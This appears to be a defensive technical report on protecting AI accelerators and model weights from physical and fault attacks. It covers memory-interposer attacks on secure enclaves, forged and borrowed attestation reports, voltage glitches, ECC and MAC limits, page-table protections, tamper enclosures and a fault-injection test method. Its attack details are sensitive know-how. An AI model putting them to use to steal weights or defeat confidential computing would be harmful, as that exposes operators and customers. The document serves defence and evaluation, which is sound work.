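Earlier researchers estimated that equipment for monitoring memory channels would cost about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs for less than $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a soldering iron. They could monitor only one of 16 memory channels, and needed control of the operating system's kernel to place the target data on that channel. A server's operator already has that control, but a visitor with only a few minutes beside the server does not, although Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes the attack itself as taking three minutes.

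| Attack | Cost of equipment | How it works | What it broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | About $10 | A memory module reports a false size | SEV-SNP's attestation |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Under €50 | An interposer redirects addresses on DDR4 | Secrecy and integrity in SGX; protection against replay in SEV-SNP |
| WireTap (2025) | Up to $1,000 | An interposer records traffic on DDR4 | SGX's secrecy, including attestation keys |
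| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000 | An interposer records traffic on DDR5 | Attestation keys of SGX and TDX; signing keys inside SEV-SNP virtual machines |

Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) gives the upper end of the price range for WireTap. TEE.fail bypassed a feature of AMD's latest processors that hides encrypted memory from the operator's software, because the feature does not protect data on the memory wires.

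### How a genuine GPU vouched for an unprotected machine

An attacker with a stolen Intel key can sign a report certifying any computer as a genuine TDX machine. Chuang and colleagues used this to defeat NVIDIA's attestation as well, without breaking a GPU. They obtained a valid report from a confidential GPU in another computer and presented it as coming from their own machine. The customer's software received two correctly signed reports while the workload ran with no protection. The researchers demonstrated this on two applications built with dstack, a toolkit for running containers in TDX. One was a front end for a language model.

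*New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* explains that the borrowing worked because NVIDIA's attestation reports don't identify the virtual machine that a GPU serves. Adding that identity would require an attacker to have a genuine GPU in the machine, but it would not protect the weights. The customer sends the decryption key to the virtual machine, so an attacker who runs a fake one can read the key before the GPU receives anything.

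For the rented confidential GPU, the hardware itself was required to keep the weights secret from the operator. An Intel host vulnerable to TEE.fail doesn't meet this requirement if the customer relies on attestation alone. No GPU fault-test result could change that, so an evaluator should examine the host's memory first.

### Glitches on the processors that set up protection

AMD stores the secret behind its attestation inside the chip, where an interposer can't observe it. A small secure processor starts before the main cores, manages the memory keys of confidential virtual machines and signs their attestation reports. In 2021 Buhren, Seifert and colleagues made this processor's boot code accept firmware that AMD had not signed by disturbing its supply voltage during start-up, on three generations of AMD server chips. Such firmware could decrypt a virtual machine's memory. The researchers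 also extracted keys that allowed them to forge reports for other machines. The faulty check is in read-only code, which AMD can't update on chips it has already sold.

The attack that extracted the first bootloader and key material from an NVIDIA boot processor also dates from 2021. It targeted the Tegra X2, a chip for cars and robots. An attacker who controls such boot code can weaken the limits of protected memory without another fault.

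AMD has since published a notice on voltage faults against its virtual machines, which the primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) lists in its references. More importantly, an attacker may no longer need a glitch. In May 2026 *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* described a software-only attack on EPYC Milan, the third generation of these chips. A flaw in how the secure processor decrypts firmware let the researchers run their own code on it, and a second flaw, in the fuse controller, exposed the seed of the chip's attestation keys.

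AMD calculates each attestation key from the chip's secret seed and the firmware's version numbers. After a security update, the chip signs with a new key, and customers can refuse reports signed with an older one. Someone who has the seed can calculate the key for any version, including the latest, so a machine with vulnerable firmware can appear fully updated. Updates can't replace the seed because it is stored in fuses. The result applies to Milan and doesn't show that newer generations have the same flaws.

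On boards with an external security chip, NVIDIA's Hopper generation adds a second check of the firmware for the GPU's first security processor. Gu and colleagues explain that the GPU's boot code and the external chip both verify this firmware. A glitch would have to defeat both checks. The next two pieces of firmware appear to get one signature check each, although NVIDIA may have duplicated these checks internally.

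Attestation adds some protection, because altered firmware should produce measurements that don't match the reference values. An attacker must therefore also corrupt the measurement, or take control before the chip makes it. After any start-up glitch that lets unsigned code run, an evaluator should request an attestation report and check whether it still passes verification. If it does, customers have no way to notice the attack.

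### The vendors' replies

Intel and AMD regard these attacks as outside their threat models. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigation for TEE.fail. The attack affects Intel's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6, but Intel (2025) said the attack didn't change its earlier position.

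NVIDIA's position is harder to reconcile with these replies. Its August 2025 white paper excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" but lists basic ones as covered, and sets the goal that interposers on PCIe and DDR memory "cannot leak data or code". For the host's memory, NVIDIA depends on encryption from Intel or AMD. Two months later, TEE.fail extracted keys with such an interposer. A customer who reads only NVIDIA's white paper would therefore expect more protection than the complete system provides.

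An update cannot close this gap. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that microcode can't change the encryption engine. An older version of SGX for personal computers resisted such attacks by varying the encryption with every write, but it could protect only 512 MB. Intel gave up this variation to protect up to 1 TB on servers. *TEE Anchor* (2026) calls it unrealistic to wait for a hardware fix, partly because makers have already dropped the stronger design for speed.

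### What survives the loss of the host's key

An attacker who steals an attestation key can forge reports that lead a customer to choose a compromised machine. The theft does not by itself expose a workload already running on an uncompromised machine, because the key signs reports and doesn't decrypt memory.

| Protection | After the theft of a host attestation key |
|---|---|
| Memory of workloads on other, untouched machines | Still encrypted with its own keys |
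| The GPU's signing key | Still secret; an attacker can borrow a genuine report but can't invent one |
| Encrypted link to the GPU | No help if the attacker runs the virtual machine, which holds the link's keys |
| Plain weights in HBM | Still hard to tap, but the attacker may already have a copy from the host |
| Proof that a new machine is protected | Lost, unless the customer has other evidence of which machine it is |

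The last row is the reason for the defences that customers now use. After learning of TEE.fail, several blockchain projects began checking where machines are or accepting only listed processors known to be in secure buildings. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) develops a way to give evidence that a confidential virtual machine is running in a particular data centre. *TEE Anchor* adds an organisation's endorsement to the hardware's attestation report, because an interposer works only if someone can install it.

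These measures require customers to trust the cloud company to keep physical attackers away from its servers, which restores some of the trust that confidential computing was meant to remove. This is still less than trusting every administrator, since encryption continues to block those who have only software access. The arrangement suits a large cloud company with guarded buildings and a reputation to lose, but no organisation could credibly vouch for the physical security of a robot in its owner's garage.

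## Error codes, integrity checks and fault sensors

The robot in the garage is unguarded, so its own hardware and software have to detect faults. Designers can add checks to stored data, address translation and the weights, or add sensors that detect the physical disturbance itself. Accelerators already have some of these measures, but several exist only as research designs for other processors.

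### How ECC can turn three flips into a wrong value

The usual error-correcting code (ECC) corrects one flipped bit in a word and detects two, but it can miscorrect three. Suppose a simplified memory stores every bit four times, so that 0 becomes 0000 and 1 becomes 1111. If one bit of a stored 0 flips, giving 0001, the decoder corrects it to 0000. If two flip, giving 0011, the decoder detects an error but can't tell which value was stored. If three flip, giving 0111, the decoder treats the remaining 0 as the error and returns 1.

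| Flips | Stored bits | How the code reads them | Value returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0001 | 0000 with one flip | 0, correct |
| 2 | 0011 | Equally far from 0000 and 1111 | None, with an error report |
| 3 | 0111 | 1111 with one flip | 1, wrong |

If three copies flip, the hardware "corrects" the only one that was still right. Real codes need far fewer check bits but have the same limit. Their valid words can differ in as few as four bits, so a word with three flips may be only one flip away from a different valid word.

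Server memory commonly has 8 check bits for every 64 data bits. On each read, the hardware recomputes the check bits and compares them with the stored ones, which gives an 8-bit pattern. In the usual design, an odd number of flips produces one of 128 patterns, 72 of which the hardware treats as an error in one particular bit. If three flips produce all 128 patterns about equally often, the hardware flips a correct bit about 56 percent of the time and reports an error otherwise.

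According to *GPUThor*, researchers have inferred that NVIDIA's GDDR6 workstation cards store 2 bytes of check bits for every 32 bytes of data. This ratio accounts for the 6.25 percent of capacity that ECC takes up. The check bits occupy ordinary memory, so fetching them also uses bandwidth and contributes to ECC's slowdown of up to 10 percent.

*GPUThor* assumes that each 16 bytes of data have their own byte of check bits, but a code that corrects every single flip and detects every double flip needs nine check bits for 128 data bits. Eight check bits provide only 128 suitable patterns, and each of the 136 bits in the word needs a different one. The cards must either use all 16 check bits together over 32 bytes or miss some double flips. Which of these is true affects how often several flips fall in the same word, so an evaluator should ask NVIDIA for the actual code before using a map of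 flips to estimate how often ECC would fail.

Stronger codes can handle more bit flips per word, but enough flips will still defeat them. *PT-Guard*, by Saxena, Saileshwar and colleagues, cites a study that found up to seven flips in a single 8-byte word of computer memory. It also notes that ECC's memory overhead rises from 12.5 to 25 percent with DDR5 modules. ECC is still worth turning on, because most flips occur alone and the error counts give an operator some warning. But the silent triple flip on an A6000 shows that ECC is not enough on its own to protect page tables.

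### Tags that depend on a secret key

A message authentication code (MAC) has no fixed limit on the number of bit flips it can detect. The memory controller computes a tag from the data and a secret key, stores the tag with the data, and recomputes it on every read. If the data has changed, the chance that the stored and recomputed tags still match is 2^−*n* for an *n*-bit tag, however many bits have flipped.

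Saxena and colleagues estimated that an attacker would need over 10^14 years against a 96-bit tag, assuming that each memory access takes 50 nanoseconds and contains a new fault. The other rows use the same assumptions.

| Tag length | Chance that a random change passes | Average time until one passes |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 1 in 65,536 | 3 milliseconds |
| 32 bits | 1 in 4.3 billion | 3.6 minutes |
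| 64 bits | 1 in 1.8 × 10^19 | 29,000 years |
| 96 bits | 1 in 7.9 × 10^28 | Over 10^14 years |

A GPU makes many accesses at once, which would shorten these times. But the attacker gets far fewer attempts if each failed check stops the workload, and even a 32-bit tag may be adequate if the device shuts down after the first failure.

The main drawback of tags is the space they take up. An 8-byte tag for every 64 bytes adds 12.5 percent, so 64 GB of weights need 8 GB of tags. Storing the tags in a separate region also requires extra memory accesses. One tag per 512 bytes would add only 1.6 percent, but the controller would have to fetch all 512 bytes to check any part of them. Larger blocks therefore suit weights, which the GPU reads in long runs, better than page table entries, which it looks up individually.

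The tag has to cover the address too. Suppose the controller requests address A, but a disturbance makes the memory return the intact word and tag from address B. If the tag depends only on the data, the two still match. The controller should instead compute the tag from the key K, the address and the data P:

> tag = MAC(K, A, P)

If a read of address A returns the word stored at B, that word has a tag made for B, so the check for A fails. Such a tag would have exposed the displaced data on the Raspberry Pi 3. Like encryption with a single key, it can't expose a wrong address translation, because the data at the wrong address has a correct tag for that address.

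Old data can also pass the check. If a glitch makes the chip skip a write, the memory still holds the previous value with its valid tag. To detect this, the controller can keep a counter *c* for each block, increase it at every write, and include it in the tag:

> tag = MAC(K, A, *c*, P)

The counters need protection as well, because an attacker who can restore old data could also restore the old counter. An 80 GB accelerator has 1.25 billion blocks of 64 bytes, and seven-byte counters for all of them would take up 8.75 GB, far too much to keep on the chip. Designers can store the counters in ordinary memory under a tree of further tags and keep only its root on the chip, but a read may then need several extra memory accesses. Model weights don't change after loading, so one version number for the whole model can replace all their counters.

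*CSI:Rowhammer* (2023), a design for computer memory, combines a MAC with error correction. It can correct at least eight bit flips in practical time, and a single flip in less than 20 nanoseconds on average. A failed MAC check doesn't reveal which bits are wrong, so the controller has to try possible corrections until the tag matches. A 64-byte block has 512 possible single flips but about 22 million combinations of three. Each attempt also adds a chance of accepting a wrong value, so extensive correction requires a longer tag.

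In *CSI:Rowhammer*, slides on the same design, Juffinger (2023) argues that earlier Rowhammer defences relied on assumptions that proved incomplete, for example that flips are rare or occur only in the row next to the attacker's. With a MAC, the worst outcome would be denial of service. This argument is strong for stored data, but a glitch could still make the controller skip the MAC comparison or wrongly accept its result.

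### SecWalk's protected page-table walk

SecWalk, by Schilling and colleagues, protects the step that a MAC on memory does not cover. They built it into CVA6, an open-source RISC-V processor, and ran it on a programmable chip.

SecWalk stores check information with every address, based on the remainders after dividing the address by 5, 7, 17, 31 and 127. For address 524,288, these remainders are 3, 2, 8, 16 and 32. If bit 18 flips, the address becomes 786,432, and the remainders become 2, 3, 12, 24 and 48, none of which match the originals. The code detects any combination of up to four bit flips. The remainders of a sum can be calculated from the remainders of the numbers added, so a program can move a pointer forward and update its check information without removing the protection.

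This alone would not detect a valid entry read from the wrong place. SecWalk therefore scrambles each page table entry, using part of the virtual address as the key. The scrambling mixes all 64 bits, so an error in any of them, including a permission flag, also damages the page number. The walk has eight steps:

1. The MMU reads the address of the topmost table from a register that also holds its check information.
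2. It separates the virtual page number from the 12-bit offset within the page, and checks that the subtraction left no offset behind.
3. It uses nine bits of the virtual page number to choose an entry in the table, and reads it.
4. It unscrambles the entry with the same nine bits.
5. It looks at the entry's flags to find out whether the entry leads to another table or to the final page.
6. If the entry leads to another table, the MMU checks the remainders of that table's address. It stops the program if they are wrong, and otherwise returns to step 3 for the next level.
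7. If the entry leads to the final page, the MMU unscrambles the page number a second time, using the whole encoded virtual page number, and checks the remainders.
8. It adds the offset, which has its own check information, and so produces a physical address that is still protected.

If a pulse moved an entry by half a cache line, as may have happened on the Raspberry Pi 3, the MMU would unscramble it with the wrong nine bits. This would produce a meaningless page number, whose remainders would almost certainly be wrong. SecWalk also covers cached translations, because it scrambles TLB entries in a similar way and checks them at every use.

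SecWalk also scrambles stored data using its physical address. A read from the wrong address therefore returns damaged data, but software can detect this only if the data has an error-detecting code. Model weights usually have no such code, so an accelerator with SecWalk would need to add one.

The design used 10 percent more logic cells on the programmable chip and less than 0.5 percent more flip-flops. Small test programs ran 7.17 percent slower on average and grew by 11.05 percent. For seL4, a small operating-system kernel, the figures were 11.6 and 13.1 percent. Protected pointers caused almost all of the software overhead and about two thirds of the extra logic. A GPU maker could reduce this overhead by protecting only the translation, but that would not catch an address that was wrong before it reached the MMU. The prototype ran at 50 MHz, so it doesn't show whether the unscrambling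 would delay TLB lookups on a GPU, whose clock is much faster.

Saxena and colleagues object that SecWalk guarantees detection of only up to four bit flips and that its code isn't cryptographic, so an attacker who can choose which bits to flip might produce a valid entry. This objection matters more for Rowhammer than for glitches, because an attacker has little control over which bits a glitch changes. For physical attacks, a larger gap is that Schilling and colleagues derived the protection from the code's properties and did not test it by injecting faults. The design also keeps the ordinary access-rights check, and a glitch could make that check allow a forbidden access.

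### PT-Guard and where to keep page tables

PT-Guard, the design by Saxena and colleagues, adds a MAC to page tables without using extra memory. The page number in a common processor's page table entry has 40 bits, but a machine with 1 TB of memory needs only 28. The eight entries in a 64-byte cache line therefore have 8 × 12 = 96 unused bits, which hold the MAC. The memory controller inserts the MAC when it writes the line and checks it during a page-table walk. If the check fails, the processor never receives the entry. The MAC covers the line's address, the page numbers and nearly all the flags.

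In simulations of 25 programs, PT-Guard slowed the processor by 1.3 percent on average and by 3.6 percent at worst. An improved version reduced the average to 0.2 percent. The controller needs less than 72 bytes of extra storage, plus about 280,000 logic gates to compute the tags. It can also repair 70 to 93 percent of damaged entries by guessing, because neighbouring entries often have similar values.

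Some GPU page tables have room for this. With the 40-bit frame numbers of NVIDIA's Hopper generation, each line has the same 96 unused bits if neither the GPU nor the host has more than 1 TB of memory. The older format has far fewer. An entry for the memory of a 48 GB card has one unused frame bit and two unassigned bits, or 24 bits per line, so a random change has a 1 in 17 million chance of passing the check. A maker could free more bits by giving up the compression tag.

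Lin and colleagues write that checks of this type could stop their attack completely, although the overhead on GPUs would depend on memory latency and bandwidth. Saileshwar worked on both projects, so this isn't an independent assessment. PT-Guard's threat model excludes physical fault injection and tampering on the chip. The tag would still catch a page table that a pulse had damaged in memory, but not a wrong TLB entry. The tag also contains no counter, so an old page table restored at the same address would pass the check.

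Lin and colleagues propose keeping GPU page tables in a separate memory region, which needs no new hardware. A scheme called CTA does this on conventional computers, but *PThammer* (2020) gets around it by disturbing the tables through the processor's page-table walks. According to *SoftTRR* (2021), the attack also defeats CATT, an earlier placement scheme. SoftTRR instead uses software to track activity near page tables and refresh them before bits flip. Saxena and colleagues argue that it has the same weakness as the refresh defences in memory chips, because it depends on knowing in advance how many activations cause a flip and how far away the flip can occur.

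For GPUs, Lin and colleagues also suggest placing page tables at random or limiting small pages. Limiting small pages would multiply the memory their attack needs by 16 to 256, to more than most GPUs have, but access to data that moves between host and GPU could take up to 256 times as long. A separate region for page tables is the better first step for a driver developer because it adds so little overhead. None of these placement schemes protects against faults injected with a coil or a glitch.

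*PTStore* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) combines a protected region for page tables with tokens that verify the pointers to them, and requires less than 0.92 percent more hardware. The tokens guard against a wrong page-table base, which a check on the entries alone would miss.

A simpler approach is to perform each page-table walk twice and compare the results. This catches a brief fault that affects only one walk. It misses a damaged entry in memory, since both walks read the same wrong value, and it doesn't protect translations already in the TLB unless the hardware duplicates those lookups too. The second walk should start after a random delay so an attacker can't easily hit both with evenly spaced pulses.

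Software can also compare a mapping with an independent record, as the proposed patches for vLLM do with its block tables. Wang and colleagues don't say how much running time this adds. Their alternative is to run a separate serving program for each customer, so that a wrong block number can't lead to another customer's text, but the operator then loses the efficiency of processing different customers' requests together. A GPU driver could check page tables against a record too, by keeping a list of each page's owner on the host and regularly comparing the GPU's entries with it, though a wrong entry would still work between comparisons.

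### Hashing weights while the model runs

Software can check the weights on an existing accelerator by periodically calculating a hash, a short fingerprint of the data, and comparing it with a reference hash. The operator should calculate the reference hash after loading, because the software may have converted the weights to another format. The operator should first confirm that the loaded weights are correct, or the reference hash will include any fault from loading. The operator should also store the reference hash outside the GPU's memory, where someone who controls a GPU page table can't simply replace it.

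A wrong weight can affect answers until the next check finds it. In the DeepSeek-V4-Pro example, each GPU held 217 GB and could read 8 TB per second, so one pass over the weights would take at least 27 milliseconds if the GPU did nothing else. If the operator allows the check 1 percent of the memory bandwidth, a pass takes 2.7 seconds, and a wrong weight can go undetected for up to that long, or about half that time on average.

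A chatbot provider could probably accept this delay and withhold each answer until the next pass has finished. A robot can't wait that long. Horvath and colleagues show their robot arm rearing up and lunging at a person's hand in 0.56 seconds. A robot needs either a much shorter interval or a separate check on its planned movements.

Hashing also misses faults that last for only one read, since the stored weights are correct when the check examines them. A checksum within the calculation can catch many of these. Suppose a layer multiplies a table of weights W by an input *x* to produce an output *y*. Before deployment, the developer adds up each column of W and stores the sums as an extra row *s*. After each multiplication, the software tests whether

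> *y*₁ + *y*₂ + … + *y*ₘ = *s* · *x*

For a table with 4,096 rows, the extra row adds about 0.02 percent to the multiplication, although summing the outputs and comparing the results also takes time. The test detects most wrong weights and wrong products, whether the errors are temporary or not. Because of rounding, the two sides never match exactly, so the software has to allow a small difference, and small errors can pass. The software must also treat NaN as a failure, which a carelessly written comparison might not do. The test can't catch an input that was wrong before the multiplication.

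### Sensors and power controls

A sensor responds to the disturbance rather than to a particular wrong value, so it could in principle protect every part of the chip at once. One common type is a test path slightly slower than the real logic, which fails first and so gives a warning before the chip's own calculations fail. For example, suppose the clock cycle is 1.00 ns, the slowest real path needs 0.90 ns, and the test path needs 0.95 ns. A voltage drop that slows the logic by 6 percent makes the test path 0.007 ns late, while the real path still finishes in 0.954 ns.

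The threshold is hard to set on a GPU because its supply voltage also dips when thousands of threads start work at the same time. Making the sensor less sensitive to avoid interrupting normal work would leave less time to react. The same test path also detects a shortened clock cycle, and an independent oscillator can show whether the main clock has changed speed.

Electromagnetic pulses are harder to detect because they may disturb only a small area. If each sensor covered 2 by 2 millimetres, a chip of 800 square millimetres would need 200 of them. Sensors also have to match the type of fault, because the one built for sampling faults missed some faults at higher clock speeds. Sensors on the main chip might not detect a pulse aimed at a separate memory package, where some of the Jetson faults occurred. The response also has to be fast, because an alarm is of little use if code can keep using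 the wrong value for 10 milliseconds before the GPU stops, as happened after detected memory errors on the A6000.

Locking the voltage and frequency controls protects against software attacks and has few drawbacks beyond the energy savings and extra speed that users lose. Intel did this after Plundervolt, but VoltPillager bypassed the lock by sending commands directly to the voltage regulator. A regulator that accepts only signed commands would stop that attack, but an attacker could still connect another power source to the supply lines. A chip that must resist attacks by its owner therefore needs sensors as well.

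For Rowhammer, the equivalent protection is inside the memory. Wang and colleagues report that recent GPU studies recommend refresh management, per-row activation counting, and stronger error correction and integrity checks. However, Saxena and colleagues describe the Half-Double attack, in which the protective refreshes helped flip bits two rows away. A chip that counts activations perfectly can therefore still fail if it refreshes too few neighbouring rows.

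### Enclosures and hardware-enabled guarantees

A metal shield over the chip and its memory weakens electromagnetic pulses, but the machine's owner can remove it. Makers of hardware security modules, which banks use to store cryptographic keys, solve this with a tamper-responsive enclosure. A fine wire mesh surrounds the electronics, and a monitoring circuit erases the keys if someone cuts or drills through it. The circuit needs its own battery, or an attacker could open the device while it is switched off.

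An accelerator is harder to enclose than a security module. It gives off far more heat, which has to leave through the enclosure, and it needs fast connections to other chips. Technicians also have to replace failed parts without setting off the alarm. Erasing keys protects only encrypted data, but an H100 holds its weights unencrypted in HBM, so the enclosure would also have to overwrite the memory. Overwriting 217 GB at 8 TB per second would take at least 27 milliseconds and need power throughout. Cutting the power is less certain to erase the data, because cold DRAM can retain it for some time.

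Some AI governance researchers want to build enclosures of this kind into AI hardware. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues propose flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) to let companies or countries verify each other's promises. A separate "guarantee processor" would monitor an accelerator's use and enforce agreed rules, such as a limit on the size of a training run. Signed updates could change these rules. A secure enclosure would protect both the processor and the accelerator from tampering, which would also make it much harder to reach the chip with a coil or a glitching device.

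A realistic cost estimate would have to include the enclosure, its cooling, hardware that can no longer be repaired and the redesign of the chip. Overheads measured on small research processors are little help in estimating any of these. Delay is another drawback, as the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues expects tamper-protection features to take years to develop.

The strongest objection concerns who controls the guarantee processor. In August 2025 NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, argued against building kill switches and backdoors into GPUs because hackers and hostile states could exploit them. His worry applies to any processor that can shut an accelerator down remotely, although he was responding to calls for government controls in general, and FlexHEG's supporters want an open design that outsiders can inspect. The guarantee processor is also a new target for fault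 injection, since a single glitch in its signature check could let an attacker replace its rules.

Enclosures make the most sense for a robot with a private model or for accelerators covered by an international agreement, because the person holding the device may be the attacker. In a guarded data centre whose customers trust the operator, ECC and better page-table protection would give more protection for less money.

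### Which measure catches which fault

The table assumes that each measure works as designed and that no second fault disables it. "MAC" means that all accelerator memory is protected by tags computed over data and address. "Perhaps" means a sensor may detect the glitch or pulse that caused the fault, but Rowhammer doesn't trigger these sensors.

| Fault | ECC | MAC | SecWalk | PT-Guard | Weight hashing | Sensors |
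|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One flipped bit in a stored weight | Corrects it | Detects it | No | No | At the next pass | Perhaps |
| Three flipped bits in one word of weights | May return a wrong value | Detects them | No | No | At the next pass | Perhaps |
| Flipped bits in a page table entry | Corrects one, detects two | Detects them | Always up to four, usually more | Detects them | No | Perhaps |
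| Intact word from the wrong address | Only if it covers addresses | Detects it | Only if the data has its own code | Only for page tables | Only if it lasts until the next pass | Perhaps |
| Skipped write, leaving old data | No | Only with counters | No | No | No, if it happened before the reference | Perhaps |
| Wrong TLB entry | No | No | Detects it | No | Unlikely | Perhaps |
| Access check that wrongly succeeds | No | No | No | No | No | Perhaps |
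| **Main reported cost** | Up to 10% speed, 6.25% capacity (GDDR6) | 12.5% extra memory for 8-byte tags | 7–12% speed, 10% logic (small processor) | 0.2–1.3% speed (simulated) | Depends on the interval | Varies by design |

ECC is the most widely documented of these measures on shipping accelerators. NVIDIA's workstation cards offer it for GDDR6, along with error counters and spare rows. NVIDIA's A100 white paper lists ECC for the HBM, caches and registers but not for the TLB, so NVIDIA would have to confirm whether the TLB is protected. Memory chips have built-in refresh defences, and newer types such as HBM3 and GDDR7 can correct some errors internally. The Jetsons' memory encryption has no integrity check. The tags and counters in NVIDIA's confidential GPUs protect data in transit from the host.

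No accelerator maker is known to have announced a protected page-table walk like SecWalk's or a MAC on page table entries like PT-Guard's. Makers publish little about fault sensors, so a chip may have some that its data sheet doesn't list. A buyer can ask which power supplies, clocks and areas of the chip the sensors cover, and what the chip does when a sensor raises an alarm.

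## Testing an accelerator and reading the results

A vendor's answers about sensors and error codes still need checking, and a laboratory can do much of that checking without the vendor's help. The laboratory should own the hardware or have the owner's written permission, because a fault on a rented card could harm other customers. It first writes down the requirement and decides which faults to consider. It then simulates those faults, injects real ones and sorts the outcomes.

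### Choosing the faults

If one tenant of a shared card must never read another tenant's memory, the evaluator first defines a violation that software can detect, such as a program in partition A receiving a value that only partition B has written.

The tester next chooses a fault model, which defines which values a disturbance may change and for how long. For a tenant using Rowhammer, the model might allow one to three flipped bits in any word of memory. For someone holding a coil over a Jetson, it would include random 16-byte blocks, wrong TLB entries, skipped writes and comparisons that give the wrong answer. A model limited to single bit flips is too narrow for physical attacks, since one pulse on the Raspberry Pi 3 changed several address translations at once.

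### What simulation can show

| Level | What the evaluator changes | What this can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | Storage circuits and wires in a model of the chip | Whether a wrong TLB entry or comparison gets past later checks | Which circuits a real pulse would disturb |
| Instruction | Registers of a running program | How a wrong number or address affects a real workload | Faults inside the MMU, caches and memory controller |
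| Stored data | Bits in page tables, weights or driver buffers | What happens once a particular value is wrong | How often the value would change, and faults outside memory |

Circuit simulation requires the vendor's design, and Chai and colleagues note that simulating a whole GPU this way can be orders of magnitude slower than running it. A vendor could simulate the MMU alone. If the MMU had 20,000 flip-flops and a page-table walk took 100 clock cycles, there would be 2 million possible single-bit flips during the walk, few enough to try them all. A buyer can ask whether the vendor has done this.

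Anyone with a GPU can inject faults at the instruction level. Chai and colleagues ran six language models, with 124 million to 3.2 billion parameters, on an A100 and flipped bits in the registers the models' programs used. They ran each model 4,000 times, with one to eight flips per run. On average, 21.7 percent of runs with one flip crashed or gave a wrong output, compared with 85.6 percent of runs with eight flips.

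Crashes accounted for most of that rise, while silent errors levelled off. The researchers suggest that a crash often ends a run before it can return a wrong answer. In a hardware test, a strong disturbance might likewise crash so many runs that silent errors no longer show up. The evaluator should therefore also test disturbances weak enough for most runs to finish.

None of the injected faults was in the MMU, so the 21.7 percent does not measure how often the A100's memory protection fails. In some runs, a flipped bit produced an address that the MMU could not translate, and the GPU logged Xid 31. In others, the wrong address was valid for the program. The MMU worked correctly in both cases, because a program is allowed to overwrite its own data. The researchers examined 200 silent errors and traced 11 percent to wrong addresses. In one of these, the program wrote a correct result to the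 wrong place.

The percentages also depend on how the researchers chose their faults. They picked at random from the instructions the program executed, but a real pulse would not hit instructions at random. Flipping the top exponent bit of a 32-bit value silently changed the output in up to 24 percent of runs, compared with less than 1 percent for the lowest bits. They used one question or passage from each of their six test sets, because a single passage took trillions of instructions.

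Changing stored data is the cheapest approach. With a modified driver, an evaluator can test all 64 single-bit flips in a page table entry and all 2,016 two-bit combinations in about 35 hours, at one minute each. The results would show what the GPU actually does with each field, which public documents don't fully specify.

Simulated rates can be too high or too low. For one stage of the robot's model, the simulations by Horvath and colleagues produced too few plans with NaN and too many changes of 100 degrees or more. The rate of these large changes was 1 to 3 percent in simulation and at most 0.7 percent with real pulses.

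### Labelling every page

The evaluator fills each page with values that identify it, to detect wrong address translations. A 16-byte record can hold the owner (2 bytes), the physical page number (4 bytes), the position within the page (2 bytes), a counter that increases with every rewrite (4 bytes) and a checksum of the other fields (4 bytes). A 4 KB page holds 256 of these records. Random data would pass the checksum about once in 4.3 billion cases.

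| Record that a read returns | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| Correct in every field | None during this read |
| Valid, but from another page | Wrong translation, or a wrong address before or after it |
| Valid, but from another position in the right page | Wrong address, but not a wrong translation, which leaves the position unchanged |
| Valid, but with an old counter | A skipped write, or an outdated copy in a cache |
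| Invalid, with a few wrong bits | Damaged data |
| Invalid and random throughout | With encrypted memory, damaged data or a wrong address on the wires |

A record from another page can come from a corrupted pointer or a corrupted address translation. The evaluator can tell these apart by mapping virtual pages to physical pages in a shuffled order. Suppose virtual page 100 maps to physical page 5,000, and virtual page 101 to physical page 9,213. If a fault flips the lowest bit of the virtual page number, the program reads the label 9,213. If it flips the lowest bit of the physical page number, the program reads the label 5,001. Trouchkine and colleagues could use equal virtual and physical addresses on the Raspberry Pi because a debug port let them query the MMU directly.

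A label belonging to another tenant is stronger evidence. If the tenants share no pages, a correctly working MMU cannot translate a wrong pointer to another tenant's page, so the fault must have affected the translation or a later step.

When a read returns the wrong page, the evaluator can narrow down the cause:

1. Read the same address again, bypassing the data caches. If the result is now correct, the fault was brief or affected only a cached copy.
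2. If it is still wrong, save the logs and copy the page tables before changing anything. The copy should go through the host, because the GPU's own translations are now suspect.
3. Clear the TLB and read again. A correct result points to a wrong TLB entry.
4. Rewrite the page table entry, clear the TLB and read again. A correct result points to the stored entry.
5. If the error remains, compare the directories, the page-table base and the partition settings with their original values, then reset the card.

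Some faults will remain unexplained. In a study of the BCM2837 and an Intel Core i3, Trouchkine and colleagues sorted faults by the values left in registers. They explained 96 percent of the faults in one experiment on the BCM2837, but only 78 percent on the Intel chip. Without debug tools, they would attribute a fault to the MMU only if no cache fault fitted the result. A test report should state the share of faults left unexplained instead of assigning every fault to the most likely part.

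Detecting misdirected writes requires scanning the whole memory after each run for records in the wrong place. At the A6000's rated 768 GB per second, scanning 48 GB takes at least 63 milliseconds. The test program should also run in two versions. One uses so many pages that the GPU has to keep consulting the page tables, and the other uses few enough for the TLB to hold every translation.

The access check needs its own test, in which a program tries to read a forbidden page while the evaluator applies the disturbance. If the read returns a label, the check failed. This test is slow because a correct refusal normally stops the program.

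Before injecting any physical fault, the evaluator should point a page table entry at the wrong page and confirm that the test program reports the wrong translation. Otherwise a result of "no wrong translations" may only mean that the program can't detect them.

### Injecting real faults

*EMMap* (Santhosh, Naik and colleagues, 2025) describes a general procedure for electromagnetic tests. The evaluator scans the chip on a coarse grid, then uses a finer grid around the places that responded. Each position needs several pulses because results vary even at a fixed position. The log should include the coil's shape and position, the settings, the timing and the firmware version, and sometimes the supply voltage and temperature.

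EMMap reports tests on two microcontrollers and a separate memory chip, and presents the results as illustrations, not as findings about those devices. It sorts faults into changes in a program's control flow, corrupted data, and system failures such as hangs. It has no class for incorrect address translations, so an accelerator test must add one.

The evaluator also has to decide how often to restart the device. *Experimental evaluation of two software countermeasures against fault attacks* (2014) reports restarting a microcontroller before every attempt, which took about one second. Horvath and colleagues restarted their Jetsons only when they stopped responding. This saves a lot of time when a machine is slow to restart, but damage from one pulse can appear in the results of the next. A reasonable compromise is to check every label between attempts, restart if any is wrong, and also restart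 at regular intervals in case a fault has changed a setting the labels don't cover.

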